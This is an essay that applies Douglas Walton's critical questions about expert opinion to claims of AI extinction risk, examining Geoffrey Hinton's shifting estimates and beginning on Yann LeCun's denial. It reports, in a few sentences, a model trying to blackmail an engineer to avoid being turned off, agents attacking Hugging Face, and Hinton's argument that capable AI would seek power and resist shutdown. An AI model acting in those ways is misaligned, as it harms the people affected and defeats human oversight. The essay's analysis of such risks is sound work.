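# Critical questions for expert opinion, applied to claims about AI risk

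## The argument from expert opinion and the six questions that test it

An argument from expert opinion concludes that something is plausibly true because an expert says so. A patient who takes a tablet on a doctor's advice relies on one, as does a jury that believes a ballistics witness. Both sides of the debate about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) also rely on such arguments. Some well-known researchers warn that AI could drive humanity extinct or escape human control, others of similar standing say that it is safe, and few listeners can check the technical grounds themselves. Informal logic, the branch of philosophy that studies arguments as people actually make them, offers six critical questions that non-experts can use to examine these arguments. Critical questions are standard questions for a particular type of argument, and each one suspends the argument until someone answers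 it. Most of this method comes from the Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton, who published a first version in 1989 and revised it for decades.

### From fallacy to defeasible argument

Logic textbooks traditionally covered the appeal to authority in the chapter on fallacies. Its Latin label, *argumentum ad verecundiam*, means "argument from modesty" and goes back to John Locke. In 1690 he described debaters who cite eminent names so that anyone who disagrees looks insolent. This social pressure persists. The publisher of Walton (1997), *Appeal to Expert Opinion*, compares challenging a scientific expert today with questioning religious authority in earlier times.

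Suspicion of expert opinion also had a philosophical basis. According to Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, logicians of a more positivistic era regarded expert testimony as subjective evidence that should always give way to empirical knowledge of the facts. Even so, textbooks classed the appeal to authority as a fallacy only with reservations. *There is no Fallacy of Arguing from Authority* cites the second edition of Irving Copi's *Introduction to Logic* (1961), which has a heading for the appeal to authority in its chapter on informal fallacies but concedes that the method is not always strictly fallacious. Few of these textbooks examined what a "part-time fallacy" might be.

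Walton resolved this by looking at cases. He and others in the field examined large numbers of real appeals to experts and found that many were reasonable, and that people plainly could not do without them in medicine, finance or the courts. But experts are often wrong. Walton takes seriously the journalist David Freedman's claim that about two thirds of the findings published in leading medical journals turned out to be mistaken, and also Freedman's remark that discarding expertise altogether "would be reckless and dangerous".

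The argument from expert opinion is defeasible, meaning that it can be accepted for now but withdrawn when new information comes in. For example, it can be sensible to accept a good doctor's diagnosis one day even if a blood test overturns it the next. In a valid deduction, by contrast, no further fact can undo the conclusion so long as the premises stand. If all humans are mortal and Socrates is human, then Socrates is mortal, whatever else we learn about him. On this account, the argument from expert opinion becomes fallacious when somebody treats the expert's word as beyond question or uses the listener's deference to prevent questions. Walton even says it is generally a mistake to *trust* experts. He means that a listener does better to accept an expert's conclusion provisionally and keep questioning it than to decide once whether the expert deserves trust.

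### The scheme

Walton calls a recurrent pattern of reasoning an argumentation scheme. The scheme for expert opinion has three premises and a conclusion:

- E is an expert in field F.
- E asserts A.
- A lies within F.
- So A may provisionally be accepted.

Each premise can fail separately. The first fails when the supposed expert has no real competence, or when nobody can tell who the expert is. Walton counts the phrase "experts say", with no name or institution given, among the most common faults in political and magazine argument. The second fails when E never said A, and the third when E's competence is in another field.

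The 1989 version concluded that A "may plausibly be taken to be true", whereas the 2008 handbook that Walton wrote with Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno concludes simply that A is true. The older wording is safer because it preserves the uncertainty. Another variant adds a fourth premise, that if an expert in F asserts something within F, then it may plausibly be taken to be true. This premise gives the argument the form of *modus ponens* (if P then Q; P; so Q), but the argument is defeasible because the conditional is a generalisation that allows exceptions.

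Reed and Walton (2002), in *Diagramming, Argumentation Schemes And Critical Questions*, considered going further and writing every critical question into the scheme as a premise. They thought this would work technically but preferred to keep the questions separate, because people tend to defer to an expert and then cannot think what to ask, and a short list reminds them.

### The six questions

The first question, which Walton calls the expertise question, is "How credible is E as an expert source?" Fallacy Files' *Misleading Appeal to Authority* gives the classic example of failure, an old television commercial in which an actor admits that he only plays a doctor and then recommends a cough medicine. Most cases are less clear-cut, because credibility comes in degrees. A newly qualified vet and one with thirty years in practice are both credible, but the second is more so. Godden and Walton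 (2006), in *Argument from Expert Opinion as Legal Evidence*, break the question down into things a layperson can look up: the person's job and employer, qualifications, standing among peers, experience and peer-reviewed publications.

The field question is next: "Is E an expert in the field F that A is in?" Suppose a cardiologist tells a woman that her back pain comes from a slipped disc. The cardiologist's expertise is in the heart, so how much the remark is worth depends on how close cardiology is to spinal medicine. It is at least closer than accounting. Godden and Walton add some less obvious checks. One is whether the field is a genuine area of knowledge, since even an astrologer may have a very high standing among astrologers. Others are whether the expert has kept up, if techniques in the field change fast, and whether expert knowledge of any kind could help to decide the issue.

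The opinion question, "What did E assert that implies A?", asks whether the expert's words support the claim that someone else draws from them. Suppose a mechanic says, "I'd change those brake pads before winter," and that evening the owner's brother tells the family that the mechanic declared the car unsafe to drive. Nobody has lied, and the mechanic may be excellent, but the mechanic didn't make that claim. The person asking should look for the original quotation, any qualifications that have been dropped, and any additional premise that came from someone else.

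The trustworthiness question, "Is E personally reliable as a source?", is about the expert's honesty rather than their knowledge. The example in Fallacy Files is a medical scientist who testifies that second-hand smoke does not harm non-smokers, and who turns out to work for a cigarette company. *Accounting for the force of the appeal to authority* (2011) argues that the usual lists of questions focus too much on expertise and too little on trustworthiness. This criticism has some force, because laypeople can often judge an expert's honesty better than their competence.

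The consistency question is "Is A consistent with what other experts assert?" Suppose one vet wants to operate on a limping dog and two others recommend six weeks of rest. The owner cannot tell who is right about the ligament, but now knows that the first vet's word is not enough to settle it. Disagreement does not necessarily defeat the argument. Godden and Walton allow an expert whose view is not generally accepted to explain why it isn't and give reasons for holding it anyway.

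The last is the backup evidence question, "Is E's assertion based on evidence?" If a heating engineer says that a boiler needs replacing, the householder can ask why. The engineer may point to a cracked heat exchanger or say that the boiler looks old. The householder could not have found the crack, but can see that it is a reason specific to this boiler and that looking old hardly is. A related worry is that no observation could ever confirm or refute the opinion.

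These six questions are the ones Walton found most useful for teaching, and he does not claim that they are exhaustive. Other lists differ. LibreTexts' *Evaluating Claims to Expertise*, a textbook chapter that teaches students to test experts instead of dismissing them, also asks whether the claim is very unusual or surprising, which none of Walton's six questions covers.

The main questions have more specific subquestions, and three of these matter a good deal in practice: is E biased, is E honest, and is E conscientious? Reed and Walton define bias as a failure to represent both sides of an issue in a balanced way, honesty as telling the truth as one sees it, and conscientiousness as care in collecting enough information. An expert may be honest but careless, or careful but an advocate, though Reed and Walton do not think being an advocate is always bad.

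Walton's writings differ on where the trio belongs. The 2014 paper puts it under expertise and cites page 217 of the 1997 book. Reed and Walton cite the same page but put it under trustworthiness, as do Godden and Walton. Trustworthiness is almost certainly right, because two earlier papers agree on it and a chemist can be dishonest and still know chemistry.

### Who has to produce the evidence

In their 2006 paper, Godden and Walton held that a critic needs no evidence to ask any of the six questions, and that asking one shifts the burden of proof to the person citing the expert. The argument is then suspended until that person replies. They compared this to American courts, where the side that offers an expert witness must show that the testimony is admissible and the other side need only raise the issue.

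The courts' experience also suggests why one question is rarely enough. In 1923, in *Frye*, a federal appeals court excluded an early lie-detector test because the theory behind it lacked general acceptance in its field, and for decades many courts used general acceptance as their only test. This is a version of the consistency question, and used alone it can exclude a reliable method merely because the method is new. In *Daubert* (1993), the Supreme Court made general acceptance one factor alongside testability, error rate and peer review, and did not strictly require any of them.

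The person citing the expert can therefore reply to a critical question by answering it directly, showing that it is irrelevant to this kind of expertise, or arguing that other strengths outweigh the gap. In a later case, the Supreme Court gave the example of a perfume tester who can tell 140 odours apart at a sniff. Such a tester has no theory to defend and does not need one to be an expert.

But if every question worked in the 2006 way, a critic could stall any expert indefinitely by asking "But might she be biased?" and then asking the same of the next expert. The opposite rule, that a critic must always bring evidence, would let someone cite an expert who had no grounds for her claim and leave the critic to prove that she had none. Walton recalls that Reed asked him in 2001 whether critical questions could appear as statements on an argument diagram. Walton had no answer, because some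 questions seemed to defeat an argument just by being asked, while others had no effect without evidence.

He and the computer scientist Thomas Gordon decided the matter question by question. They built this solution into Carneades, a computer system that represents arguments as networks of premises and conclusions and works out which conclusions stand. Carneades keeps the three ordinary premises of the scheme and turns the remaining questions into two kinds of extra premises, called assumptions and exceptions. The person citing the expert must support an assumption once anyone questions it, while the critic must support an exception.

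| Question | Treatment in Carneades | Who must bring evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise, field, opinion | Ordinary premises | The person citing the expert, unless the audience already accepts them |
| Backup evidence | Assumption: A is based on evidence | The person citing the expert, once asked |
| Trustworthiness | Exception: E is personally unreliable | The critic |
| Consistency | Exception: A is inconsistent with what other experts assert | The critic |

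In the boiler case, the argument fails without an answer to "What did you find?" If someone asks "How do we know you're honest?", the engineer's customer may reply that the engineer is honest as far as anyone knows, and the doubter must then produce a complaint or a conviction. This division is sensible because people normally expect experts to have grounds and presume them truthful, but other defaults are possible. The admissibility rules of American courts, for example, put the whole burden on the side offering the testimony, because a jury may be overawed by testimony it should never have heard.

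### Rebutters and undercutters

Walton uses the philosopher John Pollock's names for two kinds of objection to an argument. A rebutter is a reason to think the conclusion is false. An undercutter is a reason to think that the premises do not support the conclusion, which may still be true. In Pollock's example, an object looks red to me, so I conclude that it is red. Then I learn that a red lamp is shining on it. This gives me an undercutter, because the object may still be red, but its looking red is no longer a reason to think so. If I had instead scraped the surface and found it white all the way through, I would have had a rebutter.

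Most critical questions, when pressed successfully, produce undercutters. Proof that the smoke scientist works for a cigarette company takes away one reason for thinking second-hand smoke safe, but it does not show that the smoke is dangerous. Lumer (2022), in *An Epistemological Appraisal of Walton's Argument Schemes*, classified the critical questions for all the schemes in the 2008 handbook and counted 64 undercutters and only three rebuttals. People easily mistake an undercutter for a rebuttal. A critic who has exposed an expert's bias will often argue as if this refuted the expert's claim, but refuting it takes separate evidence.

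### Standards of proof

The strength of the case people should require before accepting a conclusion depends on what they plan to do with the conclusion. Gordon and Walton wrote four standards of proof into Carneades, borrowing the names from law. The audience gives each argument a weight, and only applicable arguments count, meaning those that have not been undercut and whose premises hold. Let *p* be the weight of the strongest applicable argument for a claim and *c* the weight of the strongest one against it.

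- Scintilla of evidence: there is at least one applicable argument for the claim.
- Preponderance of evidence: in addition, *p* is greater than *c*.
- Clear and convincing evidence: in addition, *p* exceeds a threshold α, and the difference *p* − *c* exceeds a threshold β.
- Beyond reasonable doubt: in addition, *c* is below a threshold γ.

The user chooses the thresholds in these definitions. Suppose α = 0.7, β = 0.3 and γ = 0.2, and the best argument for a claim weighs 0.8 and the best against it 0.4. The claim passes the first three standards but fails the fourth, because the weight of the best argument against it exceeds γ.

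Walton applies this method to a marble statue of a Greek youth, a *kouros*, that the J. Paul Getty Museum bought in 1985 for seven million dollars. One geologist, Norman Herz, put the probability that the stone came from the island of Thasos at 90 per cent. Another, Stanley Margolis, found that magnesium had leached out of the surface, which he believed could happen only over many centuries and so could not be a forger's work. But the ownership papers looked like a hoax, because a letter dated 1952 had a postcode that did not exist until 1972. The geologists' evidence might have been enough if the standard were a preponderance of evidence. However, the art world knows that forgers are clever, so the standard for calling such a piece genuine is high, and the case did not meet it. Later a marine chemist, Miriam Kastner, produced the same surface change in a laboratory. Her result did not show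 that the statue was a fake, but it greatly weakened Margolis's argument. The museum's label gives the date as about 530 BC, "or modern forgery".

The statue example also shows a gap in the formal model. Most people would think that two geologists who argue independently for authenticity make a stronger case than one. Under the four standards, however, only the strongest argument on each side counts, so more experts of equal weight add nothing. Walton acknowledges that Carneades has no method yet for adding up arguments that support one another.

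### Bob and Bill

In Walton's worked example, two experts in the same field disagree. Bob asserts A, and Bill asserts that A is false. A could be the claim that Pluto is not a planet, which Bob the astronomer defends elsewhere in Walton's paper. Both men are experts in astronomy, the claim lies within astronomy, and each has offered evidence. The audience accepts all these premises.

Bob's argument is complete. The three ordinary premises hold, he has already met the backup evidence question, and nobody has shown an exception. If his were the only argument, Carneades would mark A as "in", meaning accepted. But Bill's argument is complete in the same way and supports the opposite conclusion. Each argument is a rebutter of the other, so they cancel out and A goes "out". In this simplified scoring, "out" covers both rejected and undecided claims, and A is undecided.

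Walton mentions that standards of proof and the audience's ranking of values might break such a deadlock. The standards alone can't break it if the two arguments weigh the same, because under the definitions above, A and its denial both pass the scintilla test and both fail every stricter test. The audience has to find some reason to weigh one expert's argument more heavily. The philosopher Alvin Goldman has given the best-known advice on this problem of choosing between rival experts.

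Now a critic says that Bill is not trustworthy. In Carneades this is an exception, so the accusation alone changes nothing. The critic then adds that Bill has lied in the past, and the audience accepts it. The exception now has support and undercuts Bill's argument, which no longer counts. Bob's argument is then unopposed, so A is in again.

A is now in because the one argument against it has been removed, although Bob's evidence and the facts about Pluto have not changed. How firmly A is in still depends on Bob's argument, which meets the preponderance standard at any weight above zero but meets the two stricter standards only if it is heavy enough to clear their thresholds by itself. Walton offers the case only as a simple illustration, and real cases are less clear-cut. A lie about Bill's tax return would count for much less than a lie about his telescope readings, so anyone who applies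 the trustworthiness question to a real person will have to ask what the lie was about. If Bill's data are public, other astronomers can also check them, whatever they think of him.

### Lumer's objection

None of this explains why anyone should *believe* a claim that survives the questions. Christoph Lumer, a philosopher at the University of Siena, presses this objection to Walton at length in *Walton's Argumentation Schemes* (2016). In Walton's model, an argument succeeds when the person raising doubts has no unanswered questions left. Lumer observes that success then depends on who is listening, because a simple listener accepts nearly everything and a clever one accepts nearly nothing, even though the quality of the argument is the same for both. Someone reading a book by a dead author has no opponent, but can still ask whether the book gives good reason to accept its thesis. Rules for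 passing the burden of proof back and forth could turn out to be like the rules of chess, which determine which moves are legal but have no bearing on truth.

Lumer thinks the scheme lacks a premise about how often experts are right. His version keeps Walton's three premises and adds two. The first is that about *w* per cent of the assertions experts in this field make within it are true. The second is that the listener has no better information about the matter. The conclusion is then that A has a probability of *w* per cent. The value of *w* will differ between disciplines, and he contrasts meteorology and philosophy with physics.

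Suppose a weather forecaster predicts rain tomorrow and a market analyst predicts that share prices will rise next year. Both have good credentials, stay within their fields, speak plainly and honestly, agree with their colleagues and can show their data. If such weather forecasts come true nine times in ten and such market forecasts six times in ten, a sensible listener will be much more confident in the forecaster's prediction than in the analyst's. Under Walton's scheme, both predictions count as "plausible". Lumer concludes in the later article that Walton's schemes are "neither effective nor truly justified".

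Walton knew that the question needed an answer, and *Justification of Argumentation Schemes* (Walton 2005) is about what form the justification of a scheme should take. He had also argued that probability was the wrong tool, because if two opposed experts each confer a probability of 0.9, the probabilities of A and its denial add up to 1.8 when they must add up to 1. Lumer's position is stronger. His last premise requires the listener to consider the second expert, so the two probabilities never apply together. An unguarded version of Walton's own scheme would also make both A and its denial plausible.

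A better defence starts from what Walton thought the scheme was for. In his 2014 reply to Mizrahi's *Why Arguments from Expert Opinion are Weak* (2013), he says that the link between an expert's word and the conclusion is neither deductive nor statistical, and that scientific knowledge consists of commitments which scientists hold subject to retraction. On that view, people use the questions to decide what to accept for the time being, when they must act without knowing *w*. Lumer concedes that users of such arguments often lack established frequencies and proposes that they estimate them. An estimate is reasonable for house surveyors, who have made thousands of comparable judgements, but for a prediction about something that has never happened it would be little more than a guess. Probability theory also doesn't dictate a single replacement for Walton's scheme, since Lumer (2020), in *Arguments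 from Expert Opinion*, finds at least three correct probabilistic reconstructions of it.

This defence explains why people may have to manage without *w*, but not why passing the questions should count in a claim's favour. Walton's side can best explain that by using probability after all. *The Appeal to Expert Opinion*, an article in the journal *Cognitive Science*, rebuilds the scheme as a Bayesian network, a model in which the expert's expertise and trustworthiness determine how far the testimony should shift a listener's belief. The key quantity is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the testimony is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the listener's initial odds for the claim by this ratio gives the updated odds.

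Suppose a careful astronomer would assert A with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.1 if it were false. The ratio of these probabilities is 8, so a listener who started at odds of 4 to 1 against A should move to 2 to 1 in favour. A paid advocate who would assert A in either case has a ratio of 1, so the advocate's testimony should not change anyone's odds. Ignorance, bias, carelessness, a garbled quotation and a lack of evidence all bring the ratio closer to 1, and the critical questions are designed to catch these faults. The textbook question about surprising claims concerns the listener's starting odds.

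So an expert who passes the questions gives a listener some reason to think the claim is true, not merely a reason to accept it under the rules of debate. Lumer is still right that the scheme does not specify how strong that reason is. The size of the ratio depends on how reliably the expert's assertions match the facts, and the best evidence for that is how earlier judgements of the same kind turned out.

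## Geoffrey Hinton's extinction estimate and the question of field

Geoffrey Hinton is probably the best-known scientist to warn that AI could wipe out humanity. He received a doctorate in AI from Edinburgh in 1978, and in the 1980s he helped to popularise backpropagation, a method of adjusting a neural network's internal connections to reduce its errors. In 2012 he co-wrote the paper on AlexNet, an image-recognition network that set off the current boom in deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. He left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI, and in 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics.

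People who cite Hinton usually argue that he is an expert on AI and puts the chance that AI will kill us all at 10 to 20 per cent, so the chance is probably about that. Of Walton's six questions, the field question raises the most serious problem for this argument, because someone can know how to build neural networks without knowing what would end the human species. But the estimate itself needs checking first, since Hinton has given more than one figure.

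### Hinton's figures

In a 2023 interview, Hinton said only that it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. He also said that general-purpose AI might be 20 years away or less, whereas until recently he had expected it to take 20 to 50 years. Part of the interview appears in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*.

A year later, in a recorded conversation in 2024, he gave a much higher figure for the risk of "the existential threat": "I actually think that the risk is more than 50%." He explained that he doesn't usually say so because other people think the risk is lower, and that a figure allowing for the opinions of everybody he knows is "sort of 10 to 20%". The familiar estimate therefore combines his own view with other people's. Advocates sometimes prefer the higher figure. *But experts don’t all agree about the risks!*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion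 site to a book about the dangers of superhuman AI, gives Hinton's odds of AI "killing us all" as above 50%. This phrase is stronger than his, because many writers also count a permanent loss of human control as an existential catastrophe, even if people survive it.

The outcome Hinton was estimating shifted again in July 2025. In the transcript in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), the journalist Nicholas Thompson asks whether Hinton puts the risk of a catastrophe for humanity at about 20 per cent in the next 20 years. "More or less, yes," Hinton answers, adding that such numbers are "all just gut feelings". He had earlier compared AI to a tiger cub that might grow up to kill its owner, and a few sentences after this answer he agrees that there is a 20 per cent chance of the tiger devouring all of us. The same number had changed from an estimate of catastrophe to an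 extinction estimate, a stated probability that AI will cause human extinction.

In September 2026 the BBC's *Newsnight* asked Hinton about a warning from inside the AI company Anthropic that AI had a more than 10 per cent chance of killing everyone within ten years. According to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (2026), he replied, "A 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate to me," and added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible one. The article also describes his estimate as over 10 per cent, but the "over" came from the question. *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Hinton also said in the interview that an estimate of only 1 per cent would be silly, and that he had once thought such a disaster was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now thought it was perhaps ten or less.

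Hinton's most recent statements are vaguer. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had complained that the 10 to 20 per cent figure was "not grounded on science" and that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. In October, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, Hinton answered that he was not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus if told it had a 10 per cent chance of crashing. In November, when Kennedy (2026) asked him in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* whether AI might exterminate mankind, he gave no number and said there was "a significant chance of that".

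Hinton's 2025 figure of 20 per cent covers 20 years and his 2026 figure of 10 per cent covers ten, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that he thinks the risk has fallen. A constant yearly risk of about 1.1 per cent adds up to 20 per cent over 20 years, and almost the same yearly risk gives 10 per cent over ten. This conversion is rough because Hinton presumably expects the risk to grow as systems improve. Quoting either figure without its period leaves out part of the estimate.

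### Counting the same doubt twice

The gap between "more than 50%" and "10 to 20%" matters to anyone who combines the opinions of several experts. An expert might privately believe that the risk is 50% but report 15% out of respect for a colleague who believes it is 1% and reports that figure. A newspaper that averaged the two reports would get 8%, whereas the average of the two private views would be 25.5%.

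The newspaper has counted the colleague's doubt twice, once in the colleague's own report and once in the first expert's. To move from 50 to 15 per cent, the first expert must have given the colleague's view five sevenths of the weight (5/7 × 1 + 2/7 × 50 = 15). Averaging the two reports then gives the colleague's view six sevenths of the total weight instead of half. The same pattern appears with other kinds of average, such as the geometric mean of the odds, which some forecasters prefer. It comes to about 9 per cent for the private views and 4 per cent for the reports.

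Hinton was open about the adjustment, so neither of his figures is dishonest, and the better one to use depends on the purpose. Someone who will hear from nobody else may do well to use the 10 to 20 per cent, because it includes what Hinton knows about other people's opinions. Someone who also plans to consult the sceptics should ask for his private view. In public debate, people tend to set his 10 to 20 per cent beside a sceptic's near-zero and settle somewhere in the middle. This repeats the newspaper's mistake, because his figure already takes other people's opinions into account.

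### The six questions in brief

Hinton easily passes the expertise question if the subject is neural networks. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, a forum essay about how far to defer to him and his peers, adds that the people who build today's leading models know the details better than he does. The opinion question also has a workable answer. He thinks the danger is serious and 10 per cent is a reasonable figure for it, but he does not stand behind any exact number.

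A critic who questions an expert's trustworthiness has to produce evidence, and Huang's complaint contains none. Hinton left Google to speak freely, which if anything counts in his favour. Huang sells chips to AI companies and would lose money from a slowdown, which gives us less reason to rely on his testimony but doesn't make Hinton right. Hinton's estimate does less well on the consistency question, because Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, holds the opposite view.

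Hinton's estimate only partly satisfies the backup evidence question. He has arguments for why extinction could happen, but none of them supports 10 per cent over 2 or 40. Huang's remark about science is fair to that extent, and Hinton had said much the same a year earlier when he called his numbers gut feelings. Huang's remark applies equally to a confident statement that the risk is negligible. Hinton's dismissal of 1 per cent is also hard to reconcile with his view that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

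The bus comparison is about what to do rather than what is true. People rightly demand less evidence before staying off a bus than before declaring that it will crash, so Hinton can urge precautions and deny that he has made a prediction without contradicting himself. The comparison is limited, however, because a passenger who hears "10 per cent" will assume that the figure comes from a count of past crashes, and can usually take another bus.

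### Which field the claim belongs to

A forecast of extinction combines several smaller forecasts. In the scenario Hinton usually describes, AI systems become far more capable than people, they seek power, institutions fail to stop them, and everyone dies. The probability of the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of the four steps, each assuming the earlier steps have happened. With invented values of 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, the product is 13 per cent. Changing only the last value to 0.1 or 0.9 makes it 3 or 29 per cent. So a person could know nearly everything about the first step and still get the overall probability wrong by a large factor because they misjudged the last.

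How capable AI systems will become is mostly a question for machine learning, and Hinton's career qualifies him to address it. CBS News, in *“Godfather of AI” Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, traces today's large language models to a method he proposed in 1986 for predicting the next word in a sequence. His main argument about capability also comes from machine learning. Many copies of one network can each learn from different data and then pool what they have learned by averaging the changes to their connections. He estimates that a network with a trillion connections can share trillions of bits this way, while a human sentence carries about a hundred. Few laypeople could have devised this argument or could check it. His expertise is less helpful for predicting dates. The forum essay points out that the pioneers, like almost everyone else, did not foresee how fast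 AI would advance in the years before the essay was written, and Hinton's own timetable has shortened repeatedly.

The question of whether such systems will seek power belongs partly to machine learning, partly to the theory of rational choice and partly to alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Hinton starts from the fact that an agent needs subgoals, just as someone travelling from Switzerland to North America must first get to an airport. He argues that almost any goal is easier to reach with more power, and that an agent can't reach its goal if somebody switches it off. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports a more detailed example from September 2026, in which an AI is given the task of reducing carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that it should get rid of people,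 while a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live better. Even so, Hinton thought, a system much smarter than us would often take control because that is the way to get things done.

None of this reasoning depends on backpropagation, and a philosopher or an economist can assess it as well as Hinton can. Whether real systems behave this way is an empirical question, and his examples come from other people's tests and from incidents. In one, a model tried to blackmail the engineer who was going to turn it off. In another, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Experience with neural networks helps in interpreting such cases, but people who have it may not have studied them. Severin Field found that many AI researchers do not know basic safety concepts, although Hinton evidently does.

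The next part of the claim, whether institutions can stop such systems, concerns governments, companies and treaties. Political scientists, lawyers and historians of regulation study these, and Hinton's research gives him no advantage over them. When Thompson asked him about AI and inequality, he warned that he was "a scientist, not an economist", and the same warning would apply to his views on politics. He told reporters after a Senate briefing in September 2026 that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures. He also expects rival countries to cooperate eventually, because none of them wants AI to replace humans, though he isn't sure they will do so in time. These may be good judgements, but he makes them as a well-informed citizen with unusual access to politicians.

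Hinton's work is furthest from the question of whether everyone would die. He mentions cyberattacks, deadly viruses and the chaos that a persuasive machine could cause just by talking to people, and says there are countless other ways. Any of these might kill a great many people, but whether they would kill everyone depends on how diseases spread, how food and power supplies fail and whether isolated groups can survive. Epidemiologists and disaster researchers know more about that than computer scientists do. A takeover, in which AI systems gain power that humans cannot take back, would not necessarily kill everyone either. Hinton himself describes a benevolent superintelligence that pushes humans aside only when its task makes this essential, and people could survive that.

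### Epistemic trespassing

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne, in *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), examines experts who pass judgement on questions in another field. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace and later insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers tested the treatment and found no such effect. As the forum post *On “Epistemic Trespassing” and Intellectual Modesty* explains, Ballantyne treats a field as a narrow set of questions. An expert has enough of the relevant evidence to answer them responsibly and enough skill to interpret it well, while a trespasser lacks the evidence or the skill. Some questions are hybrids that need evidence or skills from several fields. The post's example is how to move America's electricity grids to renewable power, and whether AI will cause human extinction is another.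 An expert in only one of the fields involved knows more than a layperson but is still trespassing when they judge the whole question.

Ballantyne considers three defences that a trespasser might offer. The first is that the other field has no relevant evidence or skills, which is how most scientists justify ignoring astrologers. Hinton could hardly say this about political science or epidemiology. The second is that the trespasser's own field settles the question conclusively, but Hinton can't claim this when he calls his numbers gut feelings. The third is that the trespasser's skills transfer to the new field. Ballantyne doubts that this happens often, and cites psychological research suggesting that people transfer skills badly and overestimate their success. Even if the skills transferred perfectly, they would not supply the other field's evidence.

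The post's author thinks Ballantyne is too strict about this, partly because psychologists have had trouble replicating their field's findings. Ballantyne wants to hear a classical pianist play some jazz before accepting the pianist's claim to be able to play it. The author would also accept a record of picking up new styles by ear. Hinton has something like that record. In Lichtenberg (2026), *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, he recalls wondering about the odds that "a theoretical psychologist hiding in computer science" would win the physics prize. He has moved between fields with great success, although never into politics or epidemiology.

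Ballantyne's main lesson is that people who find they are trespassing should become much less confident. Joshua DiPaolo, in *What's Wrong with Epistemic Trespassing?* (2022), finds this analysis too limited and proposes a rival account of what is wrong with trespassing. Modesty doesn't solve every problem, because a speaker can hold a reasonable opinion and still lend it authority that comes from other work. Hinton says openly that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, which is as modest as Ballantyne could ask, but many listeners will remember the Nobel Prize and the number and forget the disclaimer.

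Hinton's best reply is that no established field has the evidence and skills to say how likely AI is to cause extinction, whereas medicine had researchers who could test Pauling's vitamins. The forum essay on the pioneers similarly argues that AI forecasting has no real experts, at least none comparable to the physicists who predicted what an atomic bomb would do. If only experts from an established field could speak about this question, nobody could, including those who say there is nothing to fear. Hinton's knowledge also bears directly on the first part of the claim and usefully on the second, which is more than most commentators can offer.

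This reply counters the charge of trespassing but does very little to support his estimate. It shows that no other single expert is clearly better placed to judge, but they could all be badly placed. The forum essay sensibly concludes that the pioneers deserve more weight than most other sources on AI risk, and that any individual expert deserves less weight on this subject than on most others. Ballantyne proposes that people from the different fields work on hybrid questions together. For the extinction claim, that would mean using Hinton's judgement for the steps he knows about and asking other people about the rest.

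### The radiologists

Hinton's critics often cite a forecast he made in 2016. He said at a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. In the 2025 interview, Thompson reminded him that most radiologists should have been out of work by then, but there were still plenty of them. Hinton replied that he had meant only the reading of medical images. He had expected AI to interpret most scans within about five years, with radiologists checking the results, and he admitted to being wrong "by about a factor of three". He partly blamed the medical profession's conservatism, and pointed to the Mayo Clinic, where AI systems and doctors already interpret images together. A factor of three would move the date to about 2031, although he declined to be held to that.

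The concession makes the original forecast sound milder than it was. Advice to stop training radiologists only makes sense if hospitals will soon need far fewer of them. A medical student who followed that advice in 2016 would have given up a career that still exists.

Even so, Huang's claim that all of Hinton's predictions have been wrong is false. Hinton kept working on neural networks from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s, when they were producing very little, and the past decade has proved him right. This success counts for a little less by the forum essay's criteria, because he favoured neural networks for their resemblance to the brain, which is probably not why they work. One missed forecast is also a poor guide to anyone's overall accuracy, especially when people remember it because it was wrong.

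Hinton was broadly right that machines would learn to read scans. His mistake was about how quickly hospitals would let them do it, which is a question about institutions rather than his own subject, AI capability. This is some evidence that his view of what AI will be able to do deserves more trust than his view of how society will respond. It does not show that he overestimates the danger. Slow adoption would give people more time to prepare, but an AI company can use a new system internally without waiting for a cautious profession to approve it.

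The radiology forecast also had a deadline at which anyone could check it, but a check of that kind is almost useless for an extinction estimate. The probability that humanity survives until 2036 is 0.90 if Hinton's estimate of 10 per cent within ten years is right, and 0.99 if a sceptic's estimate of 1 per cent is right. Survival would therefore favour the sceptic by a likelihood ratio of only 1.1.

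## Yann LeCun's denial and the conflict between equally eminent experts

Yann LeCun, the best-known expert who denies that AI could wipe out humanity, is as eminent as Hinton. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Hinton and the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Yann LeCun*, he is a professor at New York University and executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, and was previously chief AI scientist for Meta's research team.

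People who cite LeCun argue that a leading AI expert sees no danger of extinction, so there probably is none. This argument has the same form as the one from Hinton's estimate. The backup evidence question is its hardest test, because LeCun gives many reasons and some can now be checked.

### What LeCun said in October 2026

The headline of *Fortune*'s 1 October interview with LeCun, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), combines two of his answers. In the text, he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. His "zero concerns" are about recent incidents in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, went rogue, including the July attack on Hugging Face. *'I think he's completely deluded'* (Constantin, 2026) reports the two answers separately. LeCun is very confident in both answers, but evidence about the incidents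 is not automatically evidence about extinction.

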